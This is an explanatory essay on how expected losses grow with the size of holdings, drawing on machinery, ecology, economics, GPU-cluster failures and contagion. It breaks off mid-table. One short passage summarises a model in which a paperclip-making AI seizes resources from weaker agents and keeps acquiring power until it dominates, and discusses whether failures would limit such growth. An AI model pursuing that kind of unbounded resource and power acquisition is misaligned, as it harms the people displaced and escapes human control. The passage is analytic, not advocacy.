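Harm can also jump once failures pass some number k. Suppose the owner of 1,000 machines pays a penalty if more than 20 break in a year or, under a stricter contract, more than 4. The three workshops below each lose ten machines a year on average.

| Pattern of failures | Standard deviation | Chance that more than 20 break | Chance that more than 4 break |
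|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1 | 0.15% | 97% |
| Damp one year in ten | 15.3 | 10% | 60% |
| All or none | 99.5 | 1% | 1% |

Correlation makes the penalty more likely under the lenient contract but much less likely under the strict one, because bunching the failures into a few years leaves more years without failures. A higher correlation also does not always mean a greater danger. The damp workshop has a much lower r than the all-or-none workshop, but is ten times as likely to lose more than 20 machines. Calculating the expected harm therefore requires the whole distribution of failures, not just p and r.

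If a penalty threshold stays fixed while holdings grow, expected loss can rise faster than holdings, even when failures are independent. With 2,000 independent machines and the same limit of 20, the chance of a penalty rises from 0.15 per cent to 44 per cent. In the all-or-none workshop, that chance stays at 1 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a common threshold system in which two out of three sensors must work. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every sensor, so it adds the same common-cause term to this system's failure probability as to that of a simple pair.

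Finally, each failure may cost more when many units fail at once. The Basel Committee notes that lenders tend to recover less from each defaulted loan in a downturn, when the collateral may have lost value. Suppose replacement machines cost 100 each in a dry year and 200 each in a damp one, when every workshop in town needs them. The owner of 1,000 machines then pays 0.9 × 5 × 100 + 0.1 × 55 × 200 = 1,550 a year on average. Multiplying the average number of breakages, 10, by the average yearly price, 110, gives only 1,100, because most replacements happen when the price is high.

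In this example the bill is larger but still proportional to holdings. An owner with twice as many machines pays twice as much, because the weather sets the price. The result changes if the owner's own breakages push the price up. Suppose that every pair of machines that break in the same year adds 1 to the bill, because they compete for the same repairers. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average surcharge is

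½n(n − 1)[p² + rp(1 − p)].

With 1,000 machines and p at 1 per cent, the surcharge is about 50 a year if failures are independent, 540 if r is 0.1 and 5,000 if r is 1. Doubling the number of machines roughly quadruples the surcharge in all three cases. This loss grows faster than the number of machines because failed machines compete for repairers, and correlation makes it larger for any given number of machines.

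## When faster-growing loss creates a best size

Competition for repairers can limit how large the workshop should grow. Adding one machine to n creates n new pairs and raises the average surcharge by n[p² + rp(1 − p)]. Suppose each machine brings in 94 a year after ordinary breakages and upkeep, and p is 1 per cent. If failures are independent (r = 0), each new machine adds more to the surcharge than it brings in beyond 940,000 machines. This threshold falls to about 86,000 machines if r is 0.1 and to 9,400 if r is 1.

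The same reasoning applies to any expected loss. One more unit changes V(n) by v minus the marginal loss, so the agent gains from expanding while the marginal loss is below v and loses once it is above. A best size therefore lies where the marginal loss rises through v. For large holdings we can treat n as continuous and write the marginal loss as the slope of the loss curve, L′(n). The condition is then

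L′(n) = v.

Where the marginal loss falls from above v to below it, the same equation gives a worst size, and the agent would do better by growing or shrinking.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a paperclip-making AI that can take resources from anyone less powerful and spend resources on becoming more powerful. Under the model's conditions, the marginal benefit of power always exceeds its cost, so the AI keeps investing until it is the most powerful agent. This conclusion depends on the assumption about costs, and it might not hold if marginal loss rose with power.

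### How the growth rate sets the limit

Suppose that L(n) = an^k, where a sets the scale of the loss and k, which is above 1, sets how fast it grows. The marginal loss is akn^(k−1). Setting this equal to v and solving for n gives the best size:

n* = (v/(ak))^(1/(k−1)).

At n*, the expected loss is vn*/k, or 1/k of what the agent's holdings would be worth if nothing went wrong. The table uses v = 1 and shows what happens when the agent makes its holdings ten times safer by cutting a from 0.01 to 0.001.

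| k | Best size if a = 0.01 | Best size if a = 0.001 | Share lost at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10²⁹ | 91% |
| 1.5 | 4,444 | 444,444 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 33% |

The tenfold improvement in safety multiplies the best size by about three if k is 3, and by ten billion if k is 1.1. This bears on the argument between Mark Neyer and his critics about whether breakdowns would restrain a capable AI. A modest gain in reliability can raise the best size beyond anything the agent could reach if loss grows only slightly faster than holdings, but it helps much less if loss grows with the square or cube of holdings.

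### A worked example

Losses in practice are likely to mix the two kinds of growth. Take

L(n) = 0.01n + bn²,

with v = 1 and b equal to one millionth. The first term is ordinary breakage at 1 per cent. The second is a danger that grows with the number of pairs, as it might if units had to coordinate or could damage one another. The marginal loss is 0.01 + 2bn, which reaches 1 at

n = 0.99/(2b) = 495,000.

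At the best size of 495,000 units, the agent loses 4,950 units' worth to ordinary breakage and 245,025 to the quadratic term, leaving a net value of about 245,000. Counting in whole units gives the same answer, since the 495,000th unit adds barely more value than the loss it causes, and the next one would reduce the net value.

At 990,000 units the expected loss is also 990,000, so the agent can expect to keep nothing. As in the overloaded workshop, the average loss per unit is a poor guide to the best size, because it reaches 1 only at this point.

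The quadratic term would be hard to notice early on. An agent with 1,000 units loses 10 to ordinary breakage and only 1 to the quadratic term. The two losses are equal at 10,000 units, and at the best size the quadratic term makes up 98 per cent of the loss. This term almost entirely determines the best size. Eliminating ordinary breakage would raise the best size from 495,000 to 500,000 units, whereas halving b would double it.

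An agent close to the best size loses very little net value. Net value falls short of its maximum by b(n − 495,000)², so an agent with 10 per cent too many or too few units loses only 1 per cent of that maximum.

### Necessary but not sufficient

If value is linear and an agent with no holdings has nothing to lose, a best size requires superlinear loss somewhere. Suppose n* is a best size with a positive net value. Doubling the holdings adds vn* in value but can't raise the net value, so it must add at least vn* to the expected loss. Because the net value at n* is positive, vn* is more than L(n*). The expected loss at 2n* is therefore more than twice the expected loss at n*. In the worked example, doubling the holdings from 495,000 raises the expected loss from about 250,000 to 990,000.

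The reverse does not hold: loss can be superlinear at every size without creating a best one. The worked example hides this because its loss has no upper limit. At 1,980,000 units the formula gives an expected loss of 3,940,200, almost twice what the agent holds. That is impossible for an agent that can lose only its own holdings. Its expected loss is vn[1 − s(n)], where s(n) is the surviving fraction, so its net value is

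V(n) = vn·s(n).

The product n·s(n) falls only if the surviving fraction, s(n), shrinks by a larger factor than n grows. If holdings double, for example, s(n) must more than halve. A best size can therefore exist only if s(n) falls faster than 1/n somewhere.

Ecologists make the same distinction. A University of Idaho page calls competition under-compensating if a larger starting population leaves more survivors, exactly compensating if it leaves the same number, and over-compensating if it leaves fewer. Only over-compensation makes a larger holding worse. Sienicki and Sienicki, like Tarsney, find that extra options cannot make an agent worse off if the old ones keep their value and cost no more. Over-compensation violates that condition because each new unit reduces the chance that the old ones survive.

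### Three survival curves

Suppose first that the surviving fraction starts at 99 per cent and falls towards a floor of 50 per cent, as it might if a fault could spread to half the units but no further. One formula for this floor curve is

s(n) = 0.5 + 0.49/(1 + n/N),

where N sets the scale at which the danger becomes serious. The share lost rises almost fiftyfold, and loss is superlinear throughout. But the marginal loss never exceeds half of v, so each new unit adds at least half its own value and the agent still wants everything.

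The levelling curve has no floor:

s(n) = 1/(1 + n/N).

The number of survivors is n/(1 + n/N), which rises towards N without reaching it. This agent therefore also wants more units however many it has, but it gains little after the first 100N, which give it 99 per cent of the value it could ever get.

The exponential curve falls faster:

s(n) = e^(−n/N).

A surviving fraction of e^(−n/N) can describe a system that stops when any one part fails. Net value is then vne^(−n/N), and its slope is ve^(−n/N)(1 − n/N), which is positive below N and negative above it. The best size is therefore N, where the surviving fraction is 1/e, about 37 per cent.

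With N at 100,000, the expected numbers of surviving units are:

| Units held | Floor curve | Levelling curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 41,333 | 33,333 | 30,327 |
| 100,000 | 74,500 | 50,000 | 36,788 |
| 200,000 | 132,667 | 66,667 | 27,067 |
| 1,000,000 | 544,545 | 90,909 | 45 |

Fisheries scientists multiply the last two formulas by a birth rate to predict how many young fish a stock will produce. The levelling curve is then called Beverton–Holt, and the exponential one Ricker. *Circularity in fisheries data weakens real world prediction* tests both on 134 fish populations, alongside a model in which the number of young fish is proportional to the size of the stock.

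Anazawa (2019), in *Inequality in resource allocation and population dynamics models*, derives both curves from competition for a food supply that varies at random. Suppose that food comes in lumps, each lump goes to an animal at random, and one lump is enough for an animal to breed. Animals that get a lump can breed no matter how many others go hungry, so the expected number of breeders levels off as the population grows. If the animals share the food equally instead, either all of them have enough to breed or none do. In Anazawa's model, the chance that there is enough for all n animals falls exponentially with n, so the expected number of breeders can peak and then decline.

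Between these extremes, the fraction that breeds is 1/(1 + an)^b, where a is a constant and b is the number of lumps an animal needs. Ecologists also use this formula with values of b that are not whole numbers. The number of breeders levels off if b is 1 and peaks at n = 1/(a(b − 1)) if b is greater than 1. If b is 1.1, the peak comes at n = 10/a, but a population a hundred times larger still has only about 30 per cent fewer breeders. Anyone measuring such a population over a limited range could easily mistake the peak for a plateau.

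Plants show both shapes. In experiments on mixtures of species, Weiner, Cavalieri and colleagues generally found that total growth stopped rising once planting was dense enough (*Do plant communities show constant final yield?*). *Optimum Planting Density Improves Resource Use Efficiency and Yield Stability* reports that, in maize grown without irrigation, total plant weight kept rising with density, while grain weight rose and then fell. A farmer who wanted fodder would have had no reason to stop at the best density for grain.

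The exponential curve also describes a simple radio channel. In slotted ALOHA, many users share a channel divided into time slots, and a message gets through only if nobody else transmits in the same slot. If users send an average of λ messages per slot, each message survives with probability e^(−λ), and λe^(−λ) messages get through per slot. *Unsourced Random Access* (2025) gives the maximum as about 0.368, at λ = 1. *Transmission capacity of wireless networks* (2012) points out that 63 per cent of messages fail even at this maximum. At half that traffic, only 39 per cent would fail, but fewer messages would get through. A high rate of loss therefore does not prove that an agent has grown too large.

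### What upkeep changes

The levelling curve acquires a best size as soon as each unit costs something to keep. With upkeep of c per unit, the net value is vn/(1 + n/N) − cn. An extra unit adds v/(1 + n/N)² before upkeep, and setting that equal to c gives

n* = N(√(v/c) − 1),

provided that c is below v. If N is 100,000 and upkeep is 5 per cent of v, the best size is about 347,000. At 1 per cent it is 900,000. The surviving fraction at the best size is √(c/v), so an agent with upkeep of 1 per cent should expand until it expects to lose nine units in ten. Cheaper upkeep makes it worth tolerating more loss.

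Upkeep has less effect on the exponential curve, which already has a peak. Upkeep of 5 per cent of v lowers the best size from 100,000 to about 88,000. On the floor curve, each new unit always adds more than half of v, so upkeep doesn't limit growth unless it exceeds that amount. At 60 per cent of v, an agent that would otherwise keep expanding would stop at about 121,000.

For a farmer deciding how densely to plant, seed is the equivalent of upkeep. Lacasa, Gaspar and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian approach for maize yield response to plant density*, analysed trials in 24 US states. They fitted maize yield with a quadratic curve, which has a peak, and noted that yield in most other grain crops levels off instead. The most profitable density was slightly below the highest-yielding one, because the last few plants added grain worth less than their seed. At northern sites, the most profitable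 density fell from about 81,000 to 78,000 plants per hectare as the ratio of seed cost to grain price rose from 0.14 to 0.24. The adjustment for seed cost was no larger than the uncertainty about where yield peaked, so a farmer could not be confident of having found the best density.

Soybean yields are less sensitive to density, because plants with more room grow extra branches. *Early-season plant-to-plant spatial uniformity can affect soybean yields* reports that seed costs have doubled since 1997 and that farmers now sow fewer seeds. The formula predicts a change in this direction, although better seed and planting equipment have also made thinner sowing easier.

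### Damage to others

A unit that fails can also harm people outside the holding, and an owner who has to pay for that harm can lose more than the holding is worth. In 2010 a single BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. Claims Journal (2016) reported that BP estimated the total cost at $61.6 billion, and Marine Technology News later reported that BP had paid about $63.4 billion.

Liability alone doesn't create a best size, because a fixed bill for each breakage leaves net value proportional to holdings, as with the flooded neighbour. But if the damage grows faster than holdings, the loss can keep growing after the agent's own holdings would have run out. For example, the agent on the floor curve with N at 100,000 and v at 1 would otherwise want everything. If it must also pay for outside damage of bn², with b again one millionth, it does best with about 268,000 units.

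This assumes that the agent pays in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 can lose only that much, and so treats causing $100,000 of harm the same as causing $30,000. An electricity company worth a hundred million dollars might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. Bankruptcy caps the loss again, this time at everything the owner has.

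van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, work out how this cap affects the value of a growing firm. Each unit of capital earns m a year and causes accidents at a rate q. In their simplest case, every accident does more damage than the firm is worth, so the first one bankrupts it. Doubling the firm's size doubles its income but halves the average time to bankruptcy. If future income counts as much as present income, the two effects cancel and firms of every size are worth the same. At an interest rate i, a firm with n units is worth

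nm/(i + nq).

This is the levelling curve, with N equal to i/q. If each unit earns 100, interest is 5 per cent and the accident rate is 1 per cent, a firm with one unit is worth 1,667 and a firm with ten is worth 6,667. No firm can be worth more than 10,000, however many units it has. Van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that, if the interest rate is low enough, even a tiny scale disadvantage in production or safety can make the larger firm worth less than the smaller one. The result holds only if prices stay above average cost, because competition would otherwise bring a firm's value down to the price of its capital.

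An owner can also restore the cap deliberately. After a 1990 US law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, some shippers prepared to put each tanker in its own company. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, though some of that rise may have come before the law.

### When a larger scale pays again

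The condition L′(n) = v identifies a size that is better than its neighbours, but a much larger one may be better still. Suppose that 99 per cent of units survive in holdings of up to 100,000, and 50 per cent survive in anything larger. An agent with 100,000 units keeps 99,000 on average, and one more unit cuts that to about 50,000. The average number of survivors returns to 99,000 at 198,000 units and keeps rising after that. The agent has no best size because the surviving fraction falls faster than 1/n at only one point.

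In US construction in 1994, the injury rate rose and then fell with the size of the site. Van ’t Veld and colleagues reproduce figures showing 7.6 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers at sites with up to 10 workers, 14.4 at sites with 50 to 249, and 4.3 at sites with 1,000 or more. Suppose that each worker brings in $10,000 a year before injuries and that each injury costs the employer $80,000. After injuries, ten workers would bring in $39,200 on average, a hundred would lose $152,000, and a thousand would bring in $6.56 million. The dollar amounts are invented, and the rates compare different employers rather than following one as it grows. Still, the example shows that an employer with ten workers could find that hiring a few more lowered its earnings, and wrongly conclude that ten was the best size.

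The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025) reports that private industry in 2023 had 1.0 case per 100 full-time workers in the smallest establishments, 3.1 in those with 50 to 249 employees, and 2.7 in the largest. Van ’t Veld and colleagues suggest that a pattern like this, combined with limited liability and ordinary production costs, could give a firm's average costs several separate low points.

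Teams of AI agents may recover in a similar way. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight copies of a language model discuss a question in turn before one of them gave a final answer. With the larger models they tested, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the team grew. On abstract algebra, in a test that held the length of the text constant, teams built on Qwen2.5-72B got 61 per cent right with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. The drop from four agents to eight is weak evidence by itself, because it amounts to four answers out of 51, from 17 questions and three runs. As teams built on Llama-3.1-70B grew, their accuracy on philosophy questions fell and then partly recovered. Li and colleagues attribute the recovery to a majority outweighing earlier errors, not to better reasoning.

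A small trial may therefore be a poor guide to a much larger team. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes fitting a two-parameter formula to results from a small pilot. An exponent near zero means that the team's useful evidence has a fixed upper limit, while a positive exponent means that extra agents still add some. This is a practical way to tell levelling off from slow growth, but only if the formula also holds for teams larger than those in the pilot.

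An agent that grows one unit at a time and stops when the next unit would make it worse off will stay at the first peak. In the example where the survival rate drops from 99 to 50 per cent, it would remain at 100,000 units. An agent that knew the whole curve and could add more than 98,000 units at once would avoid the dip. If it had to grow gradually, it would have to weigh the losses along the way against the gains beyond 198,000 units.

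## Systems that stop when one part fails

An exponential survival curve arises whenever each part can bring down the whole. Suppose that every machine in the workshop has a probability q of catching fire during the year, independently of the others, and that any fire destroys the building. The machines survive only if none of the n catches fire, which has a probability of (1 − q)^n. The expected number of survivors is therefore

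n(1 − q)^n.

The expected loss is n[1 − (1 − q)^n] machines. While nq is small, (1 − q)^n is close to 1 − nq, so the loss is close to qn². If q is 1 per cent, an owner of ten machines loses 0.96 of a machine on average and an owner of twenty loses 3.6, almost four times as much.

Adding one machine to n multiplies the holdings by (n + 1)/n and the chance of survival by 1 − q. The addition therefore raises the expected number of surviving machines only if (n + 1)q is below 1. The best size is about 1/q, so halving the fire risk doubles it. With q at 1 per cent, 99 and 100 machines are equally good, and 36.6 survive on average in either case.

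Groups of the chips that train AI models can fail in this way on a smaller scale. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) describes clusters in which graphics processors (GPUs) work in tightly linked groups, and one failed GPU can make its whole group unusable for the shared task. When 0.1 per cent of the GPUs have failed, groups of 64 have an availability of 94 per cent. The formula gives the same figure, since 0.999^64 is about 0.938.

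### The O-ring theory of production

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model of production on this pattern. A firm makes its product in n tasks, with one worker for each. Worker i's skill, h_i, is the average share of the product's value that survives the worker's task. A skill of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw that always takes 5 per cent off its value. Expected output is

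E(y) = K^α × (h₁ × h₂ × … × h_n) × nB,

where K is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if nobody makes a mistake. Without capital, and with every worker's skill equal to 1 − q, this is B times the number of machines that survive in the workshop.

A careful worker is worth most among other careful workers because their skills multiply. Suppose two workers have a skill of 0.9, two have 0.5, and each product needs a pair. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products on average, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer therefore predicts that firms will hire workers of similar skill, which would help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

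Small differences in skill also become large differences in output. In a process with 50 tasks, workers with a skill of 0.99 preserve 61 per cent of the product's value, while those with a skill of 0.98 preserve 36 per cent. Kremer suggests this could explain part of the income gap between rich and poor countries. He concedes that each fact the model fits may have other causes, and none of them directly measures how fast losses grow with the number of tasks.

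Kremer also lets firms choose n. A more complicated product is worth more per task if everyone gets it right, so B becomes a function B(n) that rises more and more slowly. In equilibrium, when all workers have skill h, firms add tasks until

−ln h = B′(n)/B(n).

The left side is approximately the error rate, and the right side is the proportional gain in value per task from adding one more task. If B(n) grows as the square root of n and h is 0.99, the best product has about 50 tasks. If workers cost nothing, output would keep rising up to about 150 tasks, so wages account for much of the limit on complexity here. Better workers make longer processes worthwhile, so the model predicts that rich countries specialize in complicated products such as aircraft and poor countries in simpler ones such as textiles.

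This limits the complexity of one product, not the size of the firm, because Kremer's firms can repeat the whole process as many times as they like. Dividing up the work doesn't necessarily increase n. If one worker fits the bolt and another the nut, there is no reason to expect more mistakes than if one worker did both. An agent that wants to know its own limit should therefore count the ways the whole can fail, which may be far fewer than the number of parts. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a kind of job that hardly fits the model, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one.

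### Repairs that stop everyone

A failure may stop a system without destroying it. The computers that train a large AI model usually work in step, exchanging results after every short round of calculation, so if one fails, the rest have to wait. Suppose each of n machines fails at a rate of f per running hour, and each failure idles all n machines for t hours. The cluster then has fn failures per running hour, each wasting tn machine-hours, so it loses ftn² machine-hours per running hour.

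Between failures the cluster completes 1/f machine-hours of work on average, whatever its size. A larger cluster finishes this work sooner, in 1/(fn) hours, but then waits t hours just as a small one would. It is therefore running for a fraction 1/(1 + ftn) of the time, and its average output, measured in machines that never stop, is

n/(1 + ftn).

This is the levelling curve again, rising toward a limit of 1/(ft), so an agent that paid no upkeep would still want more machines. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) uses an expression of the same form for the output of a parallel computer.

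The result depends on t staying constant as the cluster grows. If larger clusters also take longer to restart, so that t = t₀ + bn, the loss includes an n³ term and output peaks at n = 1/√(fb).

### Work that has to start again

Output can also peak when t is constant, if a failure wipes out unfinished work. Suppose that a job needs u uninterrupted hours and has to restart from the beginning after any failure. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−fnu), so the job takes e^(fnu) attempts on average, of which e^(fnu) − 1 fail. Failures arrive at a rate of fn per hour, so if repairs are instant the job takes an average of (e^(fnu) − 1)/(fn) hours. Cavelan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *When Amdahl Meets Young/Daly*, derive a more general formula that reduces to this one when saving, recovery and repair take no time. Average output is the nu machine-hours of useful work divided by that time:

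fn²u/(e^(fnu) − 1).

It peaks when fnu is about 1.6, or

n ≈ 1.6/(fu).

At that size, the cluster does 41 per cent of the work it would do if nothing failed. Each machine added after that causes more work to be lost than it contributes.

The usual remedy is *checkpointing*, which means saving the state of the computation at intervals so that it can resume from the last save. Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes work when something fails. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a short derivation of the best interval. If each save takes C hours and follows W hours of work, saving takes up a fraction C/W of the time. If failures come every μ hours on average, each destroys about half an interval of work, so they waste a further W/(2μ). The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

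W = √(2μC).

The rule is named after Young and Daly. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), Young proposed the first approximation and Daly refined it to allow for recovery time.

The next table compares three clusters in which each machine fails once per 10,000 hours. In the first, every failure stops the whole cluster for ten hours but no work is lost. In the second, repairs are instant but the job needs ten uninterrupted hours. The third also has instant repairs, but it saves its progress at the best intervals, and each save takes six minutes.

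| Machines | Output if each failure stops all for ten hours | Output if a ten-hour job must restart | Output with saved progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 333 | 385 | 452 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 582 | 865 |
| 1,600 | 615 | 648 | 1,331 |
| 3,000 | 750 | 472 | 2,324 |
| 5,000 | 833 | 170 | 3,581 |

With 1,000 machines, a failure comes every 600 minutes, so the rule gives a save interval of about 85 minutes, with a total loss of roughly 14 per cent of the time. Saving moves the peak from 1,600 machines to about 80,000. A peak remains because in a large enough cluster even a single save rarely finishes before the next failure.

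### How the cost of saving grows

At the best checkpoint interval, saving and lost work together waste a fraction √(2Cfn) of the time. If C is fixed and this fraction is small, the machine-hours lost this way grow as n^1.5 instead of n². Checkpointing doesn't reduce the time the cluster spends restarting, so the ftn² term remains.

However, C may grow with n. If every machine writes its data to the same shared storage, doubling the number of machines doubles how long each save takes and how many machines wait for it, so the total machine time spent on each save quadruples. Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, estimate that a job on 2,000 nodes (separate computers) of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, spends 37 node-hours on each save. By the same formula, a job on 4,000 nodes would spend 148. Lost node-hours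 then grow as n² even with the best interval between saves, which stays at about an hour for jobs of any moderate size.

The formulas and measurements of Graziani and colleagues also imply a best size. If the storage got no faster, a single job would do the most work on about 29,000 nodes, three times as many as Frontier has. Graziani and colleagues recommend putting storage on each node instead, so that all the nodes can save at once.

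Cavelan and colleagues calculate how the best number of processors depends on reliability when a fixed fraction of the job cannot be divided among them. If saving the job's progress takes longer with more processors, the best number is proportional to λ^(−1/4), where λ is the failure rate of one processor, so processors must be 16 times more reliable to double the best number. If the saving time is constant, the best number is proportional to λ^(−1/3), and processors must be 8 times more reliable to double it.

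This limit comes partly from diminishing returns, since extra processors don't speed up the part of the job that can't be divided. But in their numerical results, Cavelan and colleagues found a limit on the best number of processors even when the whole job could be divided, if the time needed to save the work was constant or growing. The limit disappeared only when the time needed to save the work and check it for errors fell in proportion to the number of processors, which they think is rare in practice.

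### What large clusters lose

Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed evidence that failures multiply with size, using 11 months of data from two of Meta's research clusters. The average time between failures was roughly inversely proportional to the number of servers a job used, and the paper's projections closely matched the recorded times for jobs on 4 to 512 servers. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes.

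Hardware failures affected only 0.2 per cent of jobs on that cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 per cent of the running time, because large jobs are the most likely to fail. Kokolis and colleagues conclude that the loss from failures rises with the square of job size, since a larger job fails more often and loses more each time. A large job's failures can also interrupt smaller jobs. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off the cluster 548 times.

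Over the year, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, as driver bugs and faulty network links came and went.

Even so, well-run clusters of up to about 32,000 GPUs have lost little time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs made progress 97 per cent of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives 95 to 97 per cent for a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Graziani and colleagues calculate that Frontier's mix of jobs in 2024 could spend 95.7 per cent of its computing time on useful work if every job saved its progress at the best interval, and 91.4 per cent if no job saved before finishing.

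The share of time lost did not rise between 9,600 and 32,000 GPUs as the square law might suggest, but these are different clusters, and engineers had strong reasons to reduce f and t as clusters grew. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run if each server holds eight GPUs. The job used twice as many GPUs as the Llama 3 run but had only about a fifth more interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on particular faults and the quick removal of misbehaving GPUs for reducing interruptions from one cause that used to be among the most common. Some faults were still slow to trace. Seven servers caused 37 interruptions, mostly by corrupting numbers without stopping, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

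At around 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues measured a recovery time of up to ten minutes and expect a failure every 18 minutes. When recovery takes the full ten minutes, training progresses for only eight minutes in every 18, or 44 per cent of the time. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of the training time in clusters of this size.

The 44 per cent is a calculation and may be too pessimistic. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes, which matches the rate that Kokolis and colleagues found on the older research cluster. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes and, with ten-minute recoveries, would work about 80 per cent of the time.

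The growth in restart time may matter more in the long run. In tests by Salpekar and colleagues, reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. If that time kept growing linearly, the output of a fully synchronized cluster would peak, by the formula 1/√(fb), at about 220,000 GPUs if every 100,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes, or at about 370,000 if they had one every 50 minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from two measurements, and including the work lost since the last save would lower the peak. It also assumes that every failure must stop every GPU. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that letting the other groups continue while one restarts would raise the working share at 100,000 GPUs from 44 to 80 per cent.

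## Failures that spread from one unit to others

In the burning workshop, any fire destroyed the whole building, but many failures do less damage. A fire may go out after reaching one or two more machines, or it may keep spreading. *Contagion* is a process in which one unit's failure raises the chance that others fail. Unlike correlation alone, it raises the average loss, because it breaks machines that would otherwise have kept running.

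Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure leads to R more on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 units if R is 0.5, 5 if R is 0.8 and 100 if R is 0.99. Mathematicians call this kind of chain a *branching process*. The sum slightly overstates the damage, because it ignores the chance that a fire spreads to a machine that has already burnt. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, shows that this chance is negligible while the number of failures is small compared with the square root of n. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) uses the same approximation for the size of any outbreak that stays small.

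### How R depends on size

Suppose each machine stands close to four others, and a burning machine sets each of them alight with a probability of 10 per cent. R, the average number of machines that each burning machine ignites, is then about 0.4, so one fire destroys about 1.7 machines on average. If 1 per cent of machines catch fire by themselves, about 1.7 per cent burn in total, whether the workshop holds a thousand machines or a million. Contagion raises the breakage rate, but the loss is still proportional to holdings, so the owner still wants as many machines as possible.

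Bendel (2026), in *Sharp Transitions and Systemic Risk in Sparse Financial Networks*, proves a related result for randomly linked banks with only a few counterparties each. Below the threshold for large cascades, the number of banks that any one failure can reach almost certainly grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of banks, n. Doubling the network therefore adds at most a roughly fixed number of banks to the largest cascade.

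Now suppose that any machine can damage any other, perhaps because they all run on one computer network, and that a failure spreads to each of the others with probability b. R is then about bn, so it grows with holdings. If each unit also has a small probability q of failing by itself, about qn chains start and each costs 1/(1 − bn) units. The expected loss is

qn/(1 − bn),

which is superlinear. If b is 1 in 10,000, one initial failure costs about 2 units at n = 5,000 and 5 at n = 8,000. If q is also 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises from 1 unit to 4, so a holding 60 per cent larger loses four times as much.

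An agent with 8,000 units has an expected loss of 4 units, and one more unit adds only 0.0025 to that loss, so the agent would still see little reason to stop adding more. Yet at 10,000 units, R reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

Real holdings may lie between these two cases. If the number of contacts per unit keeps growing with the holding, even if slowly, and each contact stays equally dangerous, R must eventually pass 1, though that could happen at a size the agent never reaches.

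### When R is above 1

Above R = 1, a chain may still die out early, or it may become a *major outbreak* that takes a sizeable share of the holding. Call that share z. A unit survives the outbreak only if none of the nz failed units brings it down, which has a probability of (1 − b)^(nz), or about e^(−Rz). The share that survives is 1 − z, so

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

The equation always has the solution z = 0. If R is above 1, it also has a positive solution, which gives the size of a major outbreak. With 20,000 units and b at 1 in 10,000, R is 2 and the positive solution is about 80 per cent. A major outbreak then leaves about 4,060 units, fewer than an agent that started with 5,000 would expect to keep.

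A single failure does not always start a major outbreak. Let x be the probability that the chain it starts dies out, which happens only if every failure it directly causes also starts a chain that dies out. If the number of direct failures follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for many independent, unlikely events) with average R, then x = e^(−R(1−x)). Substituting 1 − z for x gives the equation above. In this model, the chance that one failure starts a major outbreak therefore equals the share of units that fail in such an outbreak. *A weighted configuration model and inhomogeneous epidemics* (2011) also notes this coincidence. At R = 2, the chance of a major outbreak is 80 per cent from one initial failure and 96 per cent from two.

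The table keeps b at 1 in 10,000 and assumes one initial failure per period.

| Units held | R | Chance of a major outbreak | Units left after a major outbreak | Average units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 4,998 |
| 8,000 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 7,995 |
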